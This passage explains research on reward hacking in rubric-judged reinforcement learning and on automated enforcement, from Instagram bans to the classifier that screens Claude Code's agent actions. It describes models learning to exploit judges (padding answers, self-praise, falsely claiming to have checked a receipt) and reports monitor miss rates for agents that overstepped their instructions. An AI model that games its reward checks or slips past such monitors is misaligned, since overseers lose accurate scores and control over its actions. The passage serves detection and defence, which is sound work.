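A rising reward can mean that the model is improving or that it has learned what the judge wrongly accepts. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. They also had three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which were not used in the training, mark the same answers with the same rubrics.

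The comparison covers 300 test questions per field and repeats every 25 training steps. A criterion is "newly credited" if the training judge marks it as met now but did not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is then

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the training judge newly credits 200 criteria of equal weight and all three stronger judges reject 130 of them, the rate is 130/200, or 65 percent. A credit that even one stronger judge accepts does not count as an error, so the measure is cautious.

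| Field | Training judge | Agreement with the stronger judges before training (%) | Exploitation rate during training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | Rose from 39 to 65 |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 15–21, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 19–28, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini agreed with stronger judges on 83 percent of medical criteria, but that figure describes ordinary answers. Training makes the answers that earn credit more common, whether or not they deserve it, so the judge's mistakes come to matter far more than their original frequency suggests. A designer who saw only the 83 percent figure might therefore have trusted the judge too much. Training models two and four times as large gave much the same medical result.

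Part of the rise may have a less worrying cause. Once a model has learned to meet the criteria within its ability, it has fewer real gains left to make, so the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. But other measures suggest real harm. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the stronger judges' score levelled off at about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model's score rose from 21.4 percent to 29.3 percent, then fell to 27.7 percent. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 31.9 percent and stayed close to that.

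The lower rates for GPT-OSS-120B may overstate its errors. It matched human experts' marks about as well as the three stronger judges did, so some of the credits those judges rejected may have been correct.

The team then sorted all 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs by cause. The examples here are from the refund shop.

| Kind of error | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them | 36.0 | "Checks the receipt and the delivery date", when the agent checked only the receipt |
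| The judge treats something unstated as if the answer had stated it | 34.6 | "Tells the customer why", when the reason is only guessable |
| The judge accepts something related but different | 29.4 | "States the 30-day limit", when the agent mentioned that time limits apply |

Language models sorted the errors, so the shares are approximate. Both training judges made nearly the same mix of errors, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other judge. Splitting compound criteria should reduce the largest group of errors.

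Three strong judges are expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. At each check, the model writes answers with the rubric in front of it. The researchers then calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric:

gap = average per token of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it)

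A gap near zero means the model answers as if it had the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this measure stopped improving partway through training. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of when the stronger judges' score peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. It cannot reveal a fault in the rubric, because it uses the rubric as its standard.

### When the rubric itself is incomplete

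A better judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and compared its answers with those of the original model on 500 questions. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions. When the same three judges compared the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. Their ratings, from 1 to 7, suggest why:

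| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. They covered more of what the rubrics listed but made more false claims. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style, and less than 9 percent rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria for including something that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of criteria for avoiding faults that it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. All the weights in the training data were positive, so the half of the formula that handles negative criteria was never used.

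This imbalance is a plausible cause, but the study did not test it by training on rubrics with more penalties. The judges without the rubrics also had some criteria. Their instructions listed the first five qualities in the table, with directions to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several mistakes. The same kind of comparison was much closer on HealthBench questions, where a majority of the judges preferred the original model 57 percent of the time, excluding ties. It seems safe to conclude that the rubric score and overall quality diverged, but how much depends on the questions and on what the judges without the rubrics had to look for.

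Applying the rubric more strictly cannot close this gap. The formula calculates an answer's reward only from the judge's marks, so two answers with the same marks get the same reward, however much they differ in ways the rubric leaves out. A more accurate judge corrects wrong marks, but it cannot add marks for criteria that aren't in the rubric.

Suppose the shop's rubric rewards the agent for stating its decision, citing the policy and explaining how to appeal. One reply does this in three true sentences. Another takes twelve, one of which falsely promises that the money will arrive within the hour. A judge that applies the rubric perfectly gives both replies the full reward. If longer replies cover all three points more often, training will favour them, and false promises may become more common too. Under implicit aggregation, the judge sets the overall score itself, so it could mark down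 the second reply, but only by using discretion that a strict rubric removes.

A rubric can also reward the wrong answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One asks for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", even though a lack of trials does not prove that the drug has no effect. Another model, told to maximize its score, gave that answer and got 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence could not support any figure got 36.

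Across 150 such questions, rubrics from eleven models scored an unsupported answer at least as high as the honest one in 8 to 26 percent of cases. These percentages depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer is unsupported. For one set of 45 rubrics, with the same answers and scores, Qin and colleagues got rates of 33, 67 and 76 percent when three different models made that decision. The questions were also chosen to be traps, and the attacking model could read the rubric. The ivermectin example still shows that a judge can follow a rubric exactly and reward a false answer because of it.

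A developer can look for such gaps before training begins. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes simulating how a model might exploit a draft rubric, then fixing the weaknesses this reveals. It criticises fixed rubrics for lacking this protection, and rubrics that change during training for responding only to behaviour the model has already shown.

### Which flaw will the model find first?

In ordinary training, several weaknesses can mix together, and nobody knows exactly when the model begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted the weakness themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B on

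reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, a set format, and praise for the answer itself. Since the two parts of the reward are separate, the researchers could see when the model began to chase the bonus at the expense of the task.

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset. After training with the self-praise bonus, it scored 36.1 percent on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 percent after training without any bonus.

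| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers early in training. A value of 0.5 means the odds of finding it in a good answer were half those in a bad one. Within each dataset, exploitation began sooner when the ratio was higher. A likely reason is that ordinary training makes good answers more common, along with any feature they tend to have. However, these results come from only six runs of one small model, so they are weak evidence for a general law.

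Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of reward hacking. It has access to the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the model has learned to exploit, and looks for the point where that behaviour began. In the six runs, its best version was off by 20 steps on average and 82 at worst. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three runs. The agent detects the problem but does not fix it. These tests also used one planted flaw at a time, so a real judge with several weaknesses could be harder to diagnose.

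It may be possible to predict the first exploited flaw before training starts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer. Some of these judges accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. The researchers call a trick's expected number of rewards per training step its exposure:

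exposure = answers per step × how often the model produces the trick × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose the refund agent writes 256 replies per step. In 2 percent of them, it falsely claims to have checked the receipt, and the judge accepts this 40 percent of the time. The false claim therefore gets past the judge about twice per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.4). Another trick gets past the judge 95 percent of the time but appears in only 0.1 percent of replies, so it succeeds about 0.24 times per step. The agent will probably learn the false claim first, even though the other trick would look more dangerous in an audit of the judge alone.

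In the main experiments, a model learned to exploit a trick in 12 of 36 runs. The first trick it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether models would exploit it. One judge was more accurate than the model it was built from (97.9 against 93.3 percent), yet on hard problems models exploited it in all three runs, compared with one of three for the less accurate judge.

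Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the model had few honest ways to earn a reward. When only one answer in a group of eight gets credit, its advantage is about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 for each credited answer when six get credit. A trick that happens to work on a difficult refund request would therefore influence the agent much more than one that works on a routine request, so the shop should include plenty of difficult requests in its tests.

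The tricks in these experiments were so rare in the original model's output that Lyu and colleagues first taught it to produce them. Runs without this preparation showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiments also used short, recognisable tricks and a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so the formula may be harder to apply to subtler behaviour, such as vague reassurance.

### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

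A model can exploit a criterion more easily when the judge rewards that criterion the same way at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore leave out a new random part of the rubric at each step. The judge scores all answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair. A stock phrase that satisfies "well organised" earns no reward when that criterion is left out.

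They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model on separate questions. The table gives Sonnet's scores in percent.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

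Dropout made little difference to the model's best score, but it reduced the decline afterwards. In science, the model trained with half the criteria still lost about 16 points between its peak and step 600, compared with about 22 without dropout. In medicine, leaving out 60 percent of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria require the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of being removed, all three are removed only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues grouped criteria with similar wording and removed whole groups at a time, which raised the later scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

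Nearly every figure comes from a single training run, and the stronger judge is itself a language model. The method is still worth trying because it needs no extra calls to a judge. However, it cannot supply a missing criterion, so if the refund rubric has no penalty for false promises, no random half of it will have one either.

### Credit for empty assurances

Judges sometimes give an answer credit for mentioning a subject even though it doesn't do what the criterion requires. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example in which a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and the rubric calls for the model to ask where the patient lives. The model's answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit. Fan and Yoon call this "vacuous credit".

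To measure how often judges credit answers that lack required content, researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0 percent of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and kept the required content, the judges gave credit to 93.1 and 95.0 percent, respectively. The judges therefore detected the missing content only some of the time. If GPT-5.5 sometimes left part of that content in place, the judges' true error rate is somewhat lower than these figures suggest.

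MetaRubric gives three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion. They measure whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

The stent answer might score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, and would earn 0.1. After each stage of training, the system rewrites unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of requirement that the model often fails. It accepts a rewrite only if the judge then agrees more closely with a panel of reference judges and a separate review finds the meaning unchanged.

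Compared with ordinary training against a fixed judge, MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points for three models. Much of that gain may not depend on the rubric, since other training algorithms that did not revise it came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric there. On the difficult part of HealthBench, removing the coverage and support checks lowered one model's score by 1.2 points.

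Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once. They found that training a fresh model on the finished rubric recovered just 5 percent of the HealthBench gain, so a developer could not expect the same benefit from copying the final wording. The deletion test is easier to reuse. The shop can delete the agent's question about a fault from a transcript, leave in a sentence such as "we take product quality seriously", and check whether its judge still gives credit for asking.

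### Weighting several judges by confidence

A developer can also train against more than one judge. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, use two, each of which reads the whole rubric and rates the answer from 1 to 5. Their method uses the probability that a judge assigns to every possible rating, which gives an expected rating and a variance. A judge's confidence is 1 / (1 + variance), and

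reward = (sum of confidence × expected rating) / (5 × sum of confidence)

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4, so its variance is 0 and its confidence is 1. The other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, which gives an expected rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. The weighted rating is (4 + 1.5) / 1.5, or 3.67, and the reward is 0.73. Plain averaging would give a rating of 3.5 and a reward of 0.70.

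The method also ignores an answer when the judges differ by more than a set amount, which was 1.2 points in the medical runs. It replaces that answer's reward with the group's average, so the advantage is zero and the answer has no effect on the model. The HealthBench scores after training were:

| Judges used in training | Plain average | Plain average, large disagreements ignored | Confidence weights | Confidence weights, large disagreements ignored |
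|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.307 | 0.347 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.295 | 0.330 | 0.364 |

Training with the best single judge led to a score of 0.339, so adding a second judge helped in only some of these set-ups. On difficult science questions, training with the full method led to a score of 0.412, compared with 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

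The medical result may also be somewhat overstated. Liu and colleagues used questions from the same benchmark to choose the disagreement threshold, and a slightly higher threshold lowered the score on those questions from 0.330 to 0.273. GPT-4o-mini both trained the winning model and graded it, although that model still came first when an unrelated judge regraded the answers.

If the refund agent lies and only one judge notices, ignoring the disagreement means the agent learns nothing from the lie. If both judges miss the lie, they agree on a wrong verdict, and training rewards the lie as though the verdict were certain. During training, the shop would do better to have a person read a sample of the disagreements before deciding to ignore them.

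### Is this what happened in the courts?

Crack cases that bunched at 280 grams and prosecutors' shortened accounts of crimes both show people adapting to what a system counts. In these cases, and in the models that wrote longer answers to get more credit, what was measured changed in the direction the system rewarded, and the measure served its purpose less well.

Training applies the pressure far more often than sentencing does. The medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues went through 12,519 questions five times and scored 16 answers to each question on every pass, for a total of about a million scored answers in roughly a day and a half. Tuttle had only 9,020 crack cases from the five years after the threshold moved. Many prosecutors handled those cases, whereas every update in a training run changes the same model, so a trick that raises the score on one question can spread to all its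 answers.

The pressure from training is probably stronger as well as more frequent than the pressure from prosecutors, though the two can't be measured on a common scale. Prosecutors care about their reputations, have other cases to prepare and face a defence lawyer who can object. In the medical runs, the only thing offsetting the reward was a small penalty for moving too far from the original model.

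Unlike a model in training, prosecutors can read the law, so those who knew about the new 280-gram threshold could respond to it at once. A model that learns by trial and error has to produce a trick before the judge can reward it, and many tricks never appear. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 examples of their 14 tricks in 174,760 answers from the untrained model. A model under strong pressure therefore won't necessarily exploit every flaw, and a designer cannot predict from the courts' experience which flaw it will find or how soon.

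Monthly audits may suit a court system, but a whole training run could begin and end between two of them. The shop should therefore have stronger judges score a fixed set of conversations every few dozen training steps, with and without the rubric. If their scores stop rising while the training judge's score keeps rising, the shop should pause the run and read the newest replies.

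## Enforcing a written policy automatically

Pausing a training run delays the shop's work, but an automated enforcer acts on its verdict at once, often against people who had no part in writing the policy. Social media companies have moderated content this way for years. Newer software that reviews an AI agent's actions before they take effect works in much the same way.

### From detection to penalty

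In 2025 Meta permanently closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, describes the case in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face.

Meta did not review either post promptly. The journalist complained to employees she knew, but after the first internal review Meta removed only a different post, a sexual insult. The second review found the threats. Meta's written policy bans threats that could lead to death, including images that express a call for violence, and reviewers decided that the bullseye was such an image. They then had to decide how serious the violation was. Meta may give an account a strike for an ordinary violation, which expires after a year, but it can close an account immediately for an "egregious" one.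 Meta judged the threats egregious and closed the account, although it had not reached the strike limit. The Board agreed with the closure but criticised the system behind it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that goes through similar stages in moments. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier checks each action the agent tries to take and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. gu-log (2026), a technology blog, reports that Anthropic supplies more than 20 blocking rules and some exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists. Users can change the rules and exceptions, and can define which websites and storage count as their own.

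| Stage | Instagram account | Coding agent | What the policy leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Did anyone look at the post? | The classifier checks every action | Which conduct gets a careful look |
| Classification | Is a bullseye a threat? | Is this storage outside the user's environment? | Whether the facts fit the words |
| Severity | Is the threat "egregious"? | Could the user undo the deletion? | Where to draw the line |
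| Consequence | Strike, restriction or closure | A block | Whether the penalty fits this case |

Some systems classify content under a written policy but leave the developer to decide what to do with the result. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that take a policy and some content and return a verdict with their reasoning. The developer can change the policy by editing its text. An ordinary classifier has to be retrained when the policy changes, because it learns from labelled examples rather than from the policy itself.

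This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a reasoning model, and that reasoning about every item is slow and expensive. For its own products, it often uses small, fast classifiers to select what the reasoning model examines, so if those classifiers select unevenly, they could bias the results here too.

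### How accurately do models follow the policy?

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations, each with three versions of a safety policy. The first version has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules, and the third restates everything in invented terms. A model passes only if it lists exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually five to seven.

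| Model and method | Independent rules (%) | With exceptions and conditions (%) | In invented terms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

The test is strict because one wrong rule out of 29 counts as a failure, and an enforcer that only has to notice some violation would do better. The correct answers also came from votes among language models, although experts agreed with over 90 percent of those they checked. Even so, the fall from 38.6 to 2.0 percent is a strong reason not to give a small model a long policy full of exceptions.

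A common mistake in the test was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled its wording, without checking the rest of the conversation. "Never really worked" could easily trigger the refund policy's exception for faulty goods in this way. Checking one rule at a time helped, but Zhang and colleagues had already gathered the exceptions relevant to each rule, and the shop would have to do the same.

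A model may also enforce rules that are not in the policy. One experiment in *LPG* (2026) deleted only the rule that a conversation had broken, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in 64 percent of cases, or 82 percent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to apply custom policies, did so in only 36 percent. It seems to have relied more on its training than on the policy it was given. The shop can run this test by deleting the 30-day limit and checking whether its enforcer still blocks late refunds.

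### Who decides what the policy means?

Some terms have no single correct reading. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that when people reasonably disagree about what a term means, a model silently picks one reading and presents the result as if it followed directly from the rule. One of their examples is OpenAI's rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. The rubric depends on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently.

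The word "harmful" in a policy is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and vague because even emotional harm has no clear boundary. A definition can remove the ambiguity but still leave the term vague. For example, if a shop defines a fault as any failure of an item to do what it was sold to do, the enforcer still has to decide whether headphones that crackle slightly at full volume are faulty.

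People and institutions routinely decide what unclear terms mean. When a court does this, a named judge gives reasons, and a higher court can overrule the decision. A model usually has none of these checks and applies its reading to far more cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement among models would not remove the problem and might make it worse, by hiding the fact that anyone had made a choice.

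One reply is that an enforcer has to give an answer. People can follow a policy only if they know how the enforcer will interpret it, and a hundred moderators who each interpret "harmful" differently would treat them worse than one model that applies a single interpretation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful.

This reply is a good reason to settle the policy's meaning, but not to let the model choose it. Enforcement is predictable only if people can find out which reading applies and rely on it to stay the same. They can't look up an unpublished reading, and a new model or new wording may change it. The people responsible for the policy should therefore choose the reading and publish it.

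Policy writers can't foresee every borderline case, but the enforcer can help find such cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a moderation system in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the policy writers.

### Does rewording the policy change the verdict?

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured how often this happens. Five models read records of AI agents' behaviour and judged them safe or unsafe under a written policy. The researchers then reworded the policy, and three people checked that the new version kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and level of acceptable risk. Because a model's verdict can change even when the policy doesn't, they calculated

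excess changes = (share of verdicts that change after rewording) − (share that change when the same prompt runs again)

| Judge | Changes on a plain rerun (%) | Excess changes, all rewordings (%) | Excess changes when exceptions move to the front (%) | Changes when a strict policy becomes lenient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
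| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

In Weng and colleagues' results, judges reacted much more strongly to a more lenient policy than to harmless rewording. The more lenient policy changed 32 to 71 percent of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, while no kind of harmless rewording added more than about 10 percentage points. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless rewording as to real changes in the policy.

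The smaller effect still matters to an enforcer that makes a million decisions. Human labels differed on about half of the cases from the main benchmark, a far higher share than usual, but the four smaller judges also had excess changes of 2.7 to 6.5 percent on the clear cases. GPT-5.6-sol had no excess changes overall, though it changed 6.3 percent of its verdicts on a plain rerun.

These results depend on the policy. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under the main policy and the most sensitive under a second one. So the shop has to test its own policy.

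Stable verdicts can still be wrong. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) treat one model with two rubrics as two evaluators, and test each for stability and for whether it gives bad answers high scores. By editing rubrics, they cut the share of deliberately flawed answers that earned high scores from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, while agreement between judges hardly changed.

### When one label fixes the penalty

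A fixed penalty in an automated system works like a mandatory minimum sentence, where the choice of charge determines the minimum. If "egregious" always means permanent closure, whoever applies that label also chooses the penalty, and nobody later in the process can adjust it for doubt or unusual circumstances.

Suppose the shop closes a customer's account for "refund fraud" but only sends a warning for an "inaccurate claim". Two customers give the same wrong delivery date. The classifier puts the probability of fraud at 49 percent for one and 51 percent for the other, perhaps because of a difference in punctuation. With a cut-off at 50 percent, the first customer gets a warning and the second loses their account. If staff could choose from a range of penalties, they could treat both customers alike by pausing their refunds for a month.

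Meta handles egregious violations separately from strikes, which it divides into regular and severe. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, the Oversight Board calls the difference between "severe" and "egregious" unclear and often contradictory. That difference can decide whether a person keeps their account. The Board also objects that Meta had no option between closing an account permanently and letting strikes accumulate, and suggests a long but temporary suspension where there are mitigating factors.

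A fixed response makes sense when delay is dangerous, as with a death threat, but only the first step has to be immediate. An automated enforcer can hide the post and lock the account within seconds, then let a person decide whether to close the account permanently.

### A million actions

Even an accurate classifier can flag more innocent actions than violations. Suppose that an enforcer checks 1,000,000 actions, of which 1,000 are violations, and that it catches 95 percent of the violations and flags 1 percent of the innocent actions.

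| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Innocent actions | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

share of flags that are correct = 950 / (950 + 9,990) = 8.7 percent

More than nine flags in ten are mistakes, because innocent actions outnumber violations by 999 to 1. If 10,000 of the million actions were violations, about 49 percent of the same enforcer's flags would be correct. Accuracy on a test set in which half the cases are violations is therefore a poor guide to how many innocent people an enforcer will penalise.

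Anthropic's auto mode reduces false alarms with a second check. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons only about the flagged actions. gu-log reports that, of 10,000 real actions, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent and the full system 0.4 percent. But the second stage also cleared some actions it should have stopped. Of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the first stage missed 6.6 percent. The full system missed 17 percent, according to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, a summary of Anthropic's tests.

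If one action in 1,000 were a violation, those rates would give:

| | Violations flagged | Innocent actions flagged | Correct flags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 934 | 84,915 | 1.1 |
| Both stages | 830 | 3,996 | 17.2 |

The real rate of violations is unknown, and with only 52 test cases the 17 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points.

### Suspension, graduated penalties and human review

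Whether 17 percent is good enough depends on what a flag triggers. In auto mode, a flag blocks the action, and the agent usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user, so a mistaken block wastes little time. After repeated blocks, the system goes back to asking the user to approve actions, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. Automatic suspension on the same evidence would be much harder to defend.

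A graduated system waits for repeated violations before it imposes a heavy penalty. Meta's *Restricting accounts* sets out the usual steps on Facebook:

| Strikes | Usual consequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2–6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | No posting or commenting for 1 day |
| 8 | The same for 3 days |
| 9 | The same for 7 days |
| 10 or more | The same for 30 days |

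Waiting for several flags before acting protects people from random errors. If the million actions are posts by 10,000 people, 100 each, and the enforcer wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent posts, someone who never breaks a rule has a 63 percent chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The chance of three or more is about 8 percent, and of five or more about 0.3 percent.

This protection depends on the errors being independent. If the enforcer misreads a person's dialect, it may flag that person repeatedly, and five strikes would be little better evidence than one. Before any long suspension, someone should therefore check whether the strikes all come from the same mistake.

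The steps also have to limit the harm in question. Meta had restricted the Instagram account in the Board's case ten times, seven times for 30 days, but the restrictions only stopped the account from broadcasting live, and the violations continued.

Human review has limits too. At three minutes each, the 10,940 flags in the first example would take 547 hours to review. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also stop looking carefully, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers who clicked through the requests themselves. This result comes from Anthropic's internal tests of its own product, but it is a reason not to count a hurried approval as human oversight.

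The shop could let its enforcer hold doubtful refunds automatically, because the shop can still pay the money the next day. A person would decide every suspension and any hold that the customer disputes. Staff would then spend their time on the penalties that do the most damage when they are wrong.

### What a notice and an appeal must contain

When the enforcer holds a refund, the customer waits for the money, even though the agent made the decision under review. The customer therefore needs an explanation. SMEX (2026), a digital rights group, argues that under international human rights standards a notice must give reasons and an accessible way to challenge the decision. The Oversight Board adds that people should learn whether automation or a government request played a part.

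For the headphones, a useful notice could contain:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and duration | We have put your $90 refund on hold until you appeal or withdraw the request. |
| Rule | Our policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, or later for faulty goods. |
| Facts and their source | The courier delivered the headphones 41 days before your request. We found no report of a fault. |
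| Who decided | An automated system made this decision. No employee has reviewed it. |
| Appeal | You can appeal free of charge for six months and add a statement or photographs. An employee will reply within five days. |

The customer can now reply that "never really worked" was a report of a fault. A notice that said only "your request violated our policy" would not give the customer a specific reason to dispute.

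Somebody has to check the model's own explanation before it is copied into the notice, as with a judge's reasons for an override. *ConsisGuard* (2026) distinguishes two problems, since an explanation can misapply the policy or fail to lead to the verdict that the model gave. The notice should at least quote the clause and the record that the enforcer used.

An appeal needs a person who can change the decision. That person should see the original evidence and the customer's statement, give reasons, and be able to undo every consequence. When Meta accepts that a post followed its rules, it restores the post and removes the strike, so the mistake doesn't count towards a later penalty.

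The EU's Digital Services Act turns much of this into law for online platforms. Under Article 20, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, platforms must give users at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. Platforms may not decide these complaints by automated means alone. Eder, Russo and colleagues explain in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that platforms must also tell users about independent dispute bodies and the courts.

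People harmed by a failure to act also need a way to complain. The journalist got a review only because she knew people at Meta. In the EU, users can also challenge a platform's decision to leave a post up. The shop should likewise let customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund and the enforcer misses the mistake.

### How often do appeals succeed?

Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems since the Act took effect, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Independent bodies overturned 52 percent of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) gives more detail about one of these bodies:

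| Dispute | Cases in which it reviewed the content | Platform's decision overturned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The platform left a post up | More than 2,100 | 63 |
| The platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52 |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35 |

Suspensions did best, but the figure covers very few of them. The Centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, and in most of them the platform did not supply the post that had led to the penalty, sometimes because it could not find it. Across all types of dispute, the Centre decided 7,378 of 10,285 cases for the user by default, without seeing the content. Counting these defaults would raise users' overall success rate from 59 to 88 percent, but a default does not show whether the original decision was right.

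Winning also may not change anything, since these rulings do not bind the platforms. At User Rights, a German dispute body, platforms ended up handling the content as it recommended in 64.9 percent of cases, but the figure was almost 90 percent for TikTok and about 13 percent for Meta's platforms. (Eder and Russo, who report these figures, work for User Rights.)

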